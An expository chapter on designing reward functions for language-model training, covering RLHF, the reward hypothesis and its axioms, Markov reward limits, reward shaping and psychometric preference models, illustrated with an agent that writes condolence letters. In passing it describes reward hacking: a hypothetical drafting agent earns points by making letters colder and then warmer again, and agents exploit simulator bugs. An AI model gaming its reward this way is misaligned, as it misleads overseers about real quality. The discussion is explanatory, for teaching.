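# Defining reward functions when human preferences resist labelling

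## Reward functions, labels and psychometric judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action according to its policy, which is now usually a neural network that gives a probability to each available action. A reward function scores each step or outcome of the agent's behaviour with a number, and training changes the policy to raise these scores. For many tasks a designer can write the reward function in a line or two. This is much harder for qualities such as warmth, humour or harmlessness, which people recognise, or believe they recognise, without being able to state a rule for them, so the scores for these qualities have to come from human judgement.

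Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

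The thermostat has to do well over a whole day, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a course of behaviour, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thermostat that earns rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over three steps has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average of $G$ over all possible outcomes under a given policy, weighted by their probability. In this standard formulation, the designer can convey what they care about to the agent only through $r$.

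### Checkable success and judged quality

The rules of chess determine who has won, so the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For an agent that writes software, the reward can come from a unit test, a short script that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one. Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with checks of this kind, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

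Suppose an agent writes letters of condolence. The user tells it who has died, who the letter is from and who will receive it, and the developer wants to reward the agent for writing warmly. A script can check that the letter spells the dead person's name correctly and has fewer than 200 words, but no script can determine whether the letter is warm.

Lambert makes a similar case with poems in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook. In February 2025 he asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he prints both results. One describes an ocean growing in the fish's heart, and the other plays on its three-second memory. The question of which poem is better has no factual answer, unlike "Who is the president of the United States?" Another goldfish poem in Lambert's book was requested with the condition that every sentence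 begin with the letter g. A program can check that condition, but readers still have to judge the poem's merit.

In a psychometric judgement, such as one of warmth, a person rates or compares a quality that nobody can observe directly. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures qualities such as intelligence and personality, treats them as latent, meaning that the evidence for them lies in people's responses. A second thermometer will expose a faulty sensor in a thermostat, but the only check on one person's judgement of a letter's warmth is another person's judgement. Each judgement depends on the reader's own losses, the letter they read just before, and what they took "warm" to mean.

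In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as latent, dependent on context, different across people and cultures, and changing over time. They ask what human feedback actually measures. Decades of research on judgement give reason to ask, since adding an irrelevant alternative can shift a person's preference between two options, and seeing a number beforehand can skew a numerical estimate. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to people who judge open-ended text.

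Other judgements are hard because people get them wrong, even though a correct answer exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work without clear criteria of success, and warns that much of AI alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of correctness is systematically flawed. The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, likewise approaches research on human error by assuming that an AI system's outputs have a true quality, knowable in theory even if nobody can discern it at once.

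The assumption that annotators are estimating a true score is natural for computer code, because code eventually works or fails. It is open to doubt for a condolence letter. There may be a fact about how a particular widow would take the letter, which annotators guess well or badly. But she might take it differently in the first week than in the third, and two thoughtful readers might still disagree after a long discussion. In that case there may be no true score. Using more careful annotators reduces error in estimating a true score, but can do little if there isn't one.

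### From labels to a trained policy

A developer who wants warm letters has to ask people to judge them. These people are called annotators, and their recorded judgements, called labels, serve as training data. A label can be a rating, say from 1 to 5, or a comparison between two letters. Lambert describes five-point comparison scales, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie, used in early work by the AI company Anthropic. Developers mostly train on comparisons, and commonly reduce even the graded ones to a record of which text the annotator chose. The chosen letter only has to be better than the other one. The method relies on people finding it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

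Annotators cannot read every letter that an agent produces in training, so developers train a reward model on labels to predict how good an output is, and use its predictions as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard three-stage form dates from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022.

1. **Instruction tuning.** A language model fresh from its first training on web text merely continues whatever text it gets. Asked who was president of the United States in 2006, one such model names George W. Bush and then drifts off into executive orders and calendar facts. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, about 10,000 in the classic recipe. For the condolence agent these would be requests paired with letters by capable writers.
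2. **Reward modelling.** The tuned model writes two or more letters for each request, and annotators say which they prefer. Developers then take a language model, usually the tuned model itself, and adapt it to output a single number. They adjust it until the letters that annotators chose tend to score higher than the letters they rejected. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 prompts.
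3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy writes letters for a further set of requests (31,000 prompts, for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring letters more likely.

The last stage is simpler than the thermostat in one respect. A letter does not alter the next request, so each episode consists of one request, one letter and one number, with no later rewards to discount. The return is just the reward. Writing $x$ for the request and $y$ for the letter, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

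$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r_\theta(x, y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters of the reward model, which replaces a hand-written rule. The last term is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

RLHF largely changes a model's manner. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests a single practice run, and tells the user it is fine to rest. RLHF can move a model from the blunt style towards the warmer one. By 2026, it is one part of a longer process in which leading developers train models over many rounds, using verifiable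 rewards for mathematics and code and human preferences for qualities that tests can't measure.

### Where the problem was posed

The idea of a learned reward as a general answer to this difficulty owes much to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written largely at the AI company DeepMind. Leike and colleagues observed that games had served research well because they come with a score or a winner, which tasks such as answering emails or running a business lack. The aim of such a task exists only in the intentions of the user, who understands it implicitly but cannot write it out. An agent still needs some grasp of that aim, if only to distinguish a brilliant solution from cheating. DeepMind's program AlphaGo once turned a game of Go in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended, while other agents have found equally unexpected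 ways to exploit bugs in their simulators.

One proposal is to fit a reward model to the user's feedback, so that it captures what to achieve, and then use reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. The user only has to judge the result, such as whether a letter works, without knowing which words made it work.

Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions behind the plan. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. In support, they pointed out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning copes well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. The analogy is weaker for warmth, because people who label photographs of cats almost always agree. The second assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They conceded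 an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. Condolence letters seem to fit the assumption well, since plenty of people who could not write a consoling letter can spot a cold one. But the plan also needs these judgements to be accurate, and a judgement that is easy to make can still be wrong.

Leike and colleagues also argued briefly that a correct reward function exists. If any courses of behaviour avoid the failures the user would object to, a reward function that gives reward exactly when the agent's history is one of them will make acceptable behaviour optimal. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help in finding the function, and it leaves open whose objections count. They put that second question outside their scope because they thought the method would work for any user's preferences given enough feedback. For a word like "warm", it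 is hard to separate finding the function from deciding whose objections count, since the choice of annotators partly determines what the word will mean to the agent.

The belief that preferences can be expressed as numbers is much older than machine learning. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later held that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey first applied the idea quantitatively in 1931. The term "reward" came from experiments on animal learning, and the mathematics of maximising it came from control engineering, where the quantity being optimised might be a machine's energy consumption.

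RLHF inherits assumptions from all of these, including that preferences exist, that numbers can capture any of them, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Each of these assumptions is disputed. A minority of economists hold that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. Some behavioural economists go further and treat "preference" as a convenient label for a mixture of habit, duty, social expectation and law. Lambert and colleagues add that control engineers could assume that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, whereas human preferences drift. They prefer to think of a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

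### Three steps that can fail

Three steps separate a developer's wish for warm letters from the letters that a trained agent writes, and any one of them can fail while the others work.

A developer who wants letters that comfort the bereaved has to turn that goal into a judgement annotators can make, such as which of two letters is warmer. The paid annotators are not grieving for the person in the letter, and may read dozens of letters in a row. They can answer sincerely and still favour endearments that a widow would find cloying from her husband's employer.

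Annotators record their judgements as labels, which are then used to train a reward model. An annotator comparing two letters may think one is warmer but presumptuous and the other is plain but right for a colleague, but the form only lets them choose one letter. The reward model is trained on thousands of these choices and must then score letters that no annotator has read. If the warmer letters in the data also happened to be longer, the model may give high scores to letters because they are long.

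Finally, training has to turn the reward into behaviour. Too little training can leave the letters cold even when the reward is right, and too much can cause over-optimisation, where the letters score ever higher but please readers less.

A cloying letter could result from a failure at any of these points, and each failure needs a different fix. Developers might need to ask a different question, ask different people, correct the reward model, or optimize less strongly against it. Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in keeping the reward model separate, because developers can then examine it independently of the policy.

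In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter at every stage of training and oversight, but that their cognitive and social properties remain strikingly under-examined. If they are right, the step from what people want to how they judge has been studied least. They name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and often conflict; they can attend to only so much output; they have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise; and they struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise.

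How much each bottleneck matters varies with the task. Limited expertise is a serious obstacle when a model writes code that its judges cannot follow, but a slight one when it writes condolence letters, which anybody can read. Attention and counterfactual reasoning matter more for these letters, because annotators read the fortieth letter of an afternoon less carefully than the first and have to imagine how a stranger would have received a letter that nobody sent. Contested values may be the hardest of the five bottlenecks to overcome here. A letter that promises a reunion in heaven will console one family and offend another, and even an annotator with unlimited time and perfect concentration would have to choose which reaction the label should reflect.

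## What a reward function says about behaviour

Even if a developer knew exactly which condolence letters they wanted, and annotators never misjudged one, the developer would still have to express that preference as a reward function, because the agent learns only from numbers. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a suitable reward always exists. According to his reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards, each a single number the agent receives.

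The reward hypothesis is informal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a goal has to be like for it to hold. The paper describes a goal as preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The same policy can lead to different histories by chance, so the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one letter and a 10% chance of another. The developer prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they always prefer the gamble it produces. The reward hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for any such preferences, some reward function and discount rank all policies in the same order. Bowling and colleagues proved that a matching reward on single steps exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also published the theorem in Lean,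 a language for computer-checked proofs.

### The five axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms in the 1940s, in their work on game theory.

Completeness means that, for any two letters, the developer either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies the axiom. A person violates it if they can neither rank justice and mercy nor consider them equally good, though philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist.

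Transitivity rules out cycles. A developer who prefers letter A to letter B, and B to C, must also prefer A to C.

Suppose the developer prefers letter A to letter B, but a coin flip decides whether letter C goes out (heads) or the developer's choice of A or B does (tails). Under independence, the developer should still choose A. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows heads, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows tails, A is better.

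If a developer prefers a warm letter to a plain one, and a plain one to an insulting one, the continuity axiom requires some probability at which the developer is indifferent between sending the plain letter for certain and gambling between the other two. A developer who would not accept even a tiny risk of an insult in exchange for extra warmth violates this axiom.

A utility function $u$ can summarise any preferences that satisfy these four axioms. It gives each history a number so that the preferred gamble always has the higher average. These numbers come from the break-even points. For example, we can set the utility of the warm letter to 1 and the insulting letter to 0. If the developer is indifferent between the plain letter and a gamble with a 90% chance of the warm letter and a 10% chance of the insulting one, the plain letter has a utility of 0.9.

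A utility function scores whole histories, while a reward function scores steps. Bowling and colleagues point out an easy way to get from one to the other. Let the reward for a step $t$ that follows a history $h$ be the change in utility it causes:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the finished history minus that of the empty one. The sum therefore ranks histories exactly as $u$ does. In this sense the first four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true, but the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it. Computing it may require remembering the whole history. Standard algorithms instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

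The fifth axiom, temporal indifference, closes this gap. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. The axiom requires that

$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the step but not on the continuations. An opening step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it or create one where there was none. With no discounting, the axiom has a simple reading. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write to a widow or to a bank, and has to load its address book first in one of the two cases. The developer must not mind which letter has to wait, even if they care far more about the widow's.

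If all five axioms hold, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is the return defined earlier, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Real people's choices often violate the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many studies. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well, so a person can have a coherent goal and still choose badly. That is a fair reply when a developer writes down a reward after careful thought, but it helps less with RLHF, where the developer has to infer the goal from people's choices.

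### Formal or informal, but not mixed

The fifth axiom can fail for ordinary preferences. Suppose a developer will accept a letter that is formal throughout or informal throughout, but not a mixture. "Dear Mrs Hall, please accept my condolences" should not be followed by "big hugs, hang in there". The agent writes one sentence at a time and chooses a formal (F) or informal (I) version of each. The state records only which sentence comes next.

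This example follows a construction by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which an agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Take a letter of two sentences with no discounting. There are only four rewards to set, one for each version of each sentence. The two uniform letters, FF and II, use each of these rewards once between them, and so do the two mixed letters, FI and IF. Writing $V$ for the return of a letter,

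$$V(FF) + V(II) = V(FI) + V(IF)$$

So the uniform letters can't both score higher than both mixed ones. Suppose the developer gives 2 points for a formal opening and 1 for an informal one, and 1 point for a formal ending and 2 for an informal one. Both uniform letters earn 3 points, but a letter with a formal opening and an informal ending earns 4.

The problem remains for letters of any length, with or without discounting. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, and suppose that "always formal" and "always informal" are both optimal from every state. The formal policy then earns $V^*(s)$ by choosing F and continuing optimally, and the informal policy earns the same by choosing I and continuing optimally:

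$$r(s, F) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, F] \;=\; V^*(s) \;=\; r(s, I) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s, I]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. At the last sentence, either choice earns the maximum. At the sentence before it, either choice followed by either ending also earns the maximum. The same reasoning applies to each earlier sentence, back to the opening, so a reward on single steps that makes both pure styles optimal also makes every letter that mixes them optimal.

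This developer considers a formal ending and an informal ending equally good on their own, but not after a formal opening. This violates the fifth axiom, under which they should remain equally good.

A less strict preference can be easier to express. If the developer objects only to letters that are informal throughout, giving 1 point for each formal sentence scores the four letters 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the three acceptable letters all score higher than the unacceptable one. But the developer cannot give those three the same score without giving the fourth that score too.

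Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are. They built small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, as formal and informal letters do at every sentence. The environments were tiny and the goals random, so the percentages are weak evidence about real tasks, but the failures clearly occur outside contrived puzzles too.

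### The cost of remembering more

The natural reply is to let the state include the sentences already written. The reward function can then subtract a point for an informal ending only if the opening was formal. Bowling and colleagues agree that a richer state removes this kind of counterexample.

In RLHF for letters, the reward model already scores whole letters, so it can penalise a mixture directly. The limits of Markov rewards therefore matter much less for this agent than the theorem might suggest. They matter more when an agent works through a long task and is rewarded along the way for steps judged separately.

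Rewards that depend on history have to cover many more cases, though. If each sentence in a 20-sentence letter has two possible versions, scoring the sentences separately takes only 40 rewards, but scoring whole letters takes 1,048,576, and that number doubles with each added sentence. For this reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. A reward model generalises from the letters that annotators have read, so they don't have to read every possible letter.

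A reward machine is a more compact form of memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, that summarises the history relevant to reward. For the condolence letters, four states would be enough: nothing written yet, formal so far, informal so far, and mixed. The reward then depends on the current state and the latest sentence, regardless of the letter's length.

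However, someone has to know in advance which part of the history is relevant, and another rule has to classify each sentence as formal or informal. A simple classifier might be good enough for formality, but a reward machine for warmth would need a rule that recognises warm sentences, which the developer lacked to start with.

### When different numbers reward the same behaviour

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) observe that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They compare rewards to sentences, which can differ in form and still have the same meaning. On their account, the meaning of a reward function is its ranking of policies, and many different functions produce the same ranking.

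The simplest way to turn one reward function into another with the same best policy is to rescale it. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every expected return ten times larger, so the best policy stays the same. Adding 5 points to the score of every finished letter doesn't change the best policy either. Adding a point for every sentence can change it, because that rewards length.

Rescaling the reward matters in RLHF because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the trained policy as dividing the penalty's weight, $\beta$, by 10.

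Other transformations preserve the order of letters but not of gambles. A policy that always produces a letter scoring 3 is better than one with an even chance of producing a letter scoring 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. If the developer squares all the scores, the letters stay in the same order, but the first policy now scores 9 and the second averages 12.5, so the second policy becomes the better one.

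Another harmless change is potential-based shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards to guide it while it learns. Extra rewards of other kinds can encourage the wrong behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If she isn't penalised for slower days, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again.

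An agent that revises drafts could do the same. Suppose it earns a point whenever a revision is warmer than the previous draft. By making the letter colder and then warmer again, it collects 5 points in 10 revisions without improving anything. The cure, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, is to charge for backsliding as well. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, here the warmth of the draft, and changes the reward to

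$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, a revision that lowers the warmth by 1 now loses a point and the one that restores it adds a point, so the cycle yields no net reward. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero once the episode ends, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and his co-authors also showed that extra rewards without this form can change which behaviour is optimal.

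Large changes to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged, while tiny ones can reverse it. Suppose a developer scores letters from 0 to 10 on warmth and restraint, then combines the two scores using weights that add up to 1. Letter A scores 8 for warmth and 4 for restraint, and letter B scores 4 for warmth and 8 for restraint. If the weight on warmth drops from 0.51 to 0.49, a system that picks the letter with the higher combined score switches from A to B.

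| Weight on warmth | Weight on restraint | Letter A | Letter B | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 6.04 | 5.96 | A |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 5.96 | 6.04 | B |

The two rewards differ by less than a tenth of a point on either letter, yet they lead a fully trained agent to write opposite kinds of letter. A developer therefore learns little about a reward model's accuracy from how close its scores are to some reference, and needs to check which letters it scores highest.

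A designer can also trivially write a reward for any fixed deterministic policy (one that always makes the same choice in the same state) that they can specify in full. The agent gets 1 point whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal from every state. But a designer who already knew the right next word for every possible letter could have the agent copy it without using a reward. Leike and colleagues' argument that a correct reward function exists has the same weakness. Bowling and colleagues object more broadly to defining goals by behaviour, because an agent given its goal in that form has little left to work out.

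### Rewards written by hand

Before reward models became common, designers usually chose reward values themselves. Abel and colleagues collect some difficulties that researchers have reported. One group found it hard to set a dollar penalty for a household robot scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Another described well-intentioned designers whose reward functions led to behaviour they had not wanted.

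A reward can look sensible and still express the wrong amount of caution. Abel and colleagues demonstrated this on a standard textbook exercise, a four-by-three grid with a flag in one square and a fire in another. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the flag and loses 1 for entering the fire. It slips 35% of the time, moving sideways instead of in the intended direction. The researchers wanted either of two extremely careful policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire never steps towards the flag, but moves in a safe direction and relies on a slip to carry it forward.

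One algorithm takes a set of acceptable policies and a description of the environment, then either computes a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Over 50 runs with the computed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two careful policies. With the usual rewards of 1 and −1, it settled on behaviour slightly different from both, because those rewards make a less careful route optimal. The comparison favours the computed reward, however, because the algorithm was given the acceptable policies in advance. A designer who knows only that the agent should "be careful near the fire" would not have those policies to give it.

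Even a good reward function may not work in a new environment. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks, a reward function can express the task in each of several environments separately, but no single one works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function, however well they understand the task.

James MacGlashan and co-workers found that when people give rewards during training, the rewards tend to depend on the agent's whole policy and not just on its latest action. A teacher might praise a curt writer for one kind phrase but expect much more from a fluent one. This is good teaching, but an algorithm that treats the rewards as fixed will assign the same phrase different values at different times.

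### Whether one number is enough

Some researchers think that the single number is sufficient in a much stronger sense. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as learning and perception, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To gather many, it might have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting company. They also argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and that a general method is preferable to separate methods for special cases.

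The defenders have a good point about trade-offs. An agent that writes a letter has to decide how much restraint to give up for warmth, even if the trade-off is never stated. If it decides this consistently enough to satisfy the axioms, a single number can record the result.

The pebble example, however, concerns what an agent becomes able to do, while the condolence letter also raises the question of whether it does what people want. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the pebble collector closely resembles a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. If almost any reward can produce great ability in a rich enough world, the choice of reward matters more. Whether trained models come to seek reward is a separate question.

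Vamplew and colleagues also argue that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one letter scores 10 for warmth and 0 for restraint, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extreme letters gets 5 or more, so the balanced letter, which always gets 4, never wins. This is an objection to adding up the scores, but there are other ways to combine them into a single number. If the developer scores each letter by the lower of its two ratings, the balanced letter gets 4 and the others get 0.

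Strict priorities are harder to express as a reward. A developer might insist on accuracy first and let warmth decide only between equally accurate letters. With whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, multiplying accuracy by 11 and adding warmth ranks individual letters correctly, but it can misrank policies when their ratings are averaged. A policy that averages 10 for accuracy and 5 for warmth gets 115 points, while a less accurate one that averages 9.9 and 10 scores higher, at 118.9. With a larger weight on accuracy, the same error still occurs for smaller differences in average accuracy, because strict priority violates the continuity axiom.

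Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example that limits on average behaviour can break independence. A concrete case would be a developer who wants the warmest letters possible, provided that no more than 1% contain a factual error.

| Policy | Average warmth | Letters with an error | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1% | Yes |
| B | 8 | 2% | No |
| C | 2 | 0% | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 3.5 | 0.5% | Yes |
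| Half B, half C | 5 | 1% | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B because B exceeds the cap on errors. But when half of the letters come from C instead, both mixtures are allowed, and the developer prefers the one with B because it is warmer. No single expected utility function can represent both preferences, yet many people would consider a cap on errors sensible.

One remedy is to give the agent several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards defines exactly that set. A policy counts as acceptable if its return on each reward reaches a given minimum.

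Two rewards, each with a minimum score of 0, solve the formal-or-informal problem for a letter of two sentences. The first reward gives 1 point for a formal opening and −1 for a formal ending, and the second does the reverse. The two uniform letters score 0 on both rewards and pass, while each mixed letter scores −1 on one of them and fails. But an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether each sentence is formal also averages 0 on both rewards, even though half of its letters are mixed. Miura's theorem covers deterministic policies, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

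Richer ways of stating goals also have limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating goals, including reward machines, several methods that use multiple rewards, and a logic for conditions that must hold "eventually" or "always". For each pair, it establishes whether one can express everything the other can. Several of the practical options can each express goals that the others cannot. The most expressive can rank policies in any order, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise them efficiently. Every option has drawbacks, but the ordinary reward function has the advantage of working with most existing algorithms.

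Vamplew and colleagues' argument about what is practical is stronger than their argument about what is possible. The engineers who build a self-driving car have to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm, but they are usually not the people who should decide the balance, and it may need to change later. If the agent learns about each objective separately, others can inspect the trade-offs, adjust them without starting again, and find out which objective led to a bad decision. A letter from an employer needs more restraint than one from an old friend, and separate scores for warmth and restraint would let the same system handle both. A single overall score can also take account of the sender, but only if annotators judged enough letters of each kind, and it doesn't show how they weighed warmth against restraint.

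In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take a more moderate position. They count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field, and they recommend that researchers keep using rewards while staying aware of what the axioms exclude. The axioms exclude some common attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Together, these two choices violate the independence axiom, yet many people stand by them.

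Their other main concern is completeness. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. An annotator asked which of two letters is warmer at least knows which respect to consider, but one asked which is better must first decide what "better" means, and the label does not record that decision.

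## How psychometrics turns judgements into numbers

Labels record choices, and turning choices into numbers is an old problem in psychology. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike built a scale of handwriting quality from sample pages. He had to decide how far apart to place the samples, although their quality couldn't be measured directly. In 1927, Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to estimate such distances from people's choices alone.

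### Thurstone's law

Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A reader who compares the same two letters twice may find A warmer the first time and B warmer the second. Thurstone supposed that a reader's impression of a letter's warmth varies around a typical value each time they look at it, and that they pick whichever letter seems warmer at the time. Chance variation rarely reverses the order of two letters that differ greatly in warmth, but it often does when they are close. We can therefore estimate how much warmer A is than B from the share of choices that go to A.

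If the impressions follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the distance is

$$S_A - S_B = z_{AB}\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the typical impressions, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are their spreads, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions. $z_{AB}$ is the share of choices for A, converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%.

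The correlation accounts for influences on a reader's impressions of both letters at once. It is positive when a generous mood makes both seem warmer than usual, but it can also be negative, because a gushing letter can make the other look cold. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero for items as complex as handwriting.

The full law has more unknowns than the choices can determine, so applying it requires simplifying assumptions. In the simplest version, every letter has the same spread and the correlation is zero. Measured in units of that spread, the distance between letters A and B is $1.41\,z_{AB}$, so a letter chosen over another 75% of the time lies 0.95 units above it.

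Equal preference shares imply equal distances only when the items are equally ambiguous, meaning that readers' impressions of each item have the same spread. Suppose the spread is 4 points for letter A, 6 for B and 9 for C, while B's typical impression is 4 points above A's and C's is 6 points above B's. Readers will then prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often, although the second gap is 50% larger. Thurstone used a case with these proportions to show this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, and he doubted that pieces of English composition would be equally ambiguous. Condolence letters probably aren't either, since readers will differ more over a letter with an affectionate joke about the dead man than over a plain one.

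Thurstone also applied the law to the seriousness of offences, as he recalled in *The Measurement of Value*, so the method was used early on for judgements closely related to harm. The law requires no physical quantity behind the judgement, so he noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the shares are proportions of similar judgements, not of correct ones. If every reader mistakes flattery for warmth, the law will rank the most flattering letter as the warmest, even when it works as intended.

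### Bradley-Terry and the reward model's loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. In effect it replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same shape and a simpler formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. If A wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

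*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what a developer assumes by using this formula on annotators: every response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. If that distribution is normal instead, the result is Thurstone's model. The same formula also follows if the randomness comes from each comparison rather than from differences between annotators. So a score gap of 1.10 may mean that three quarters of annotators consistently prefer A, or that every annotator picks A three times out of four.

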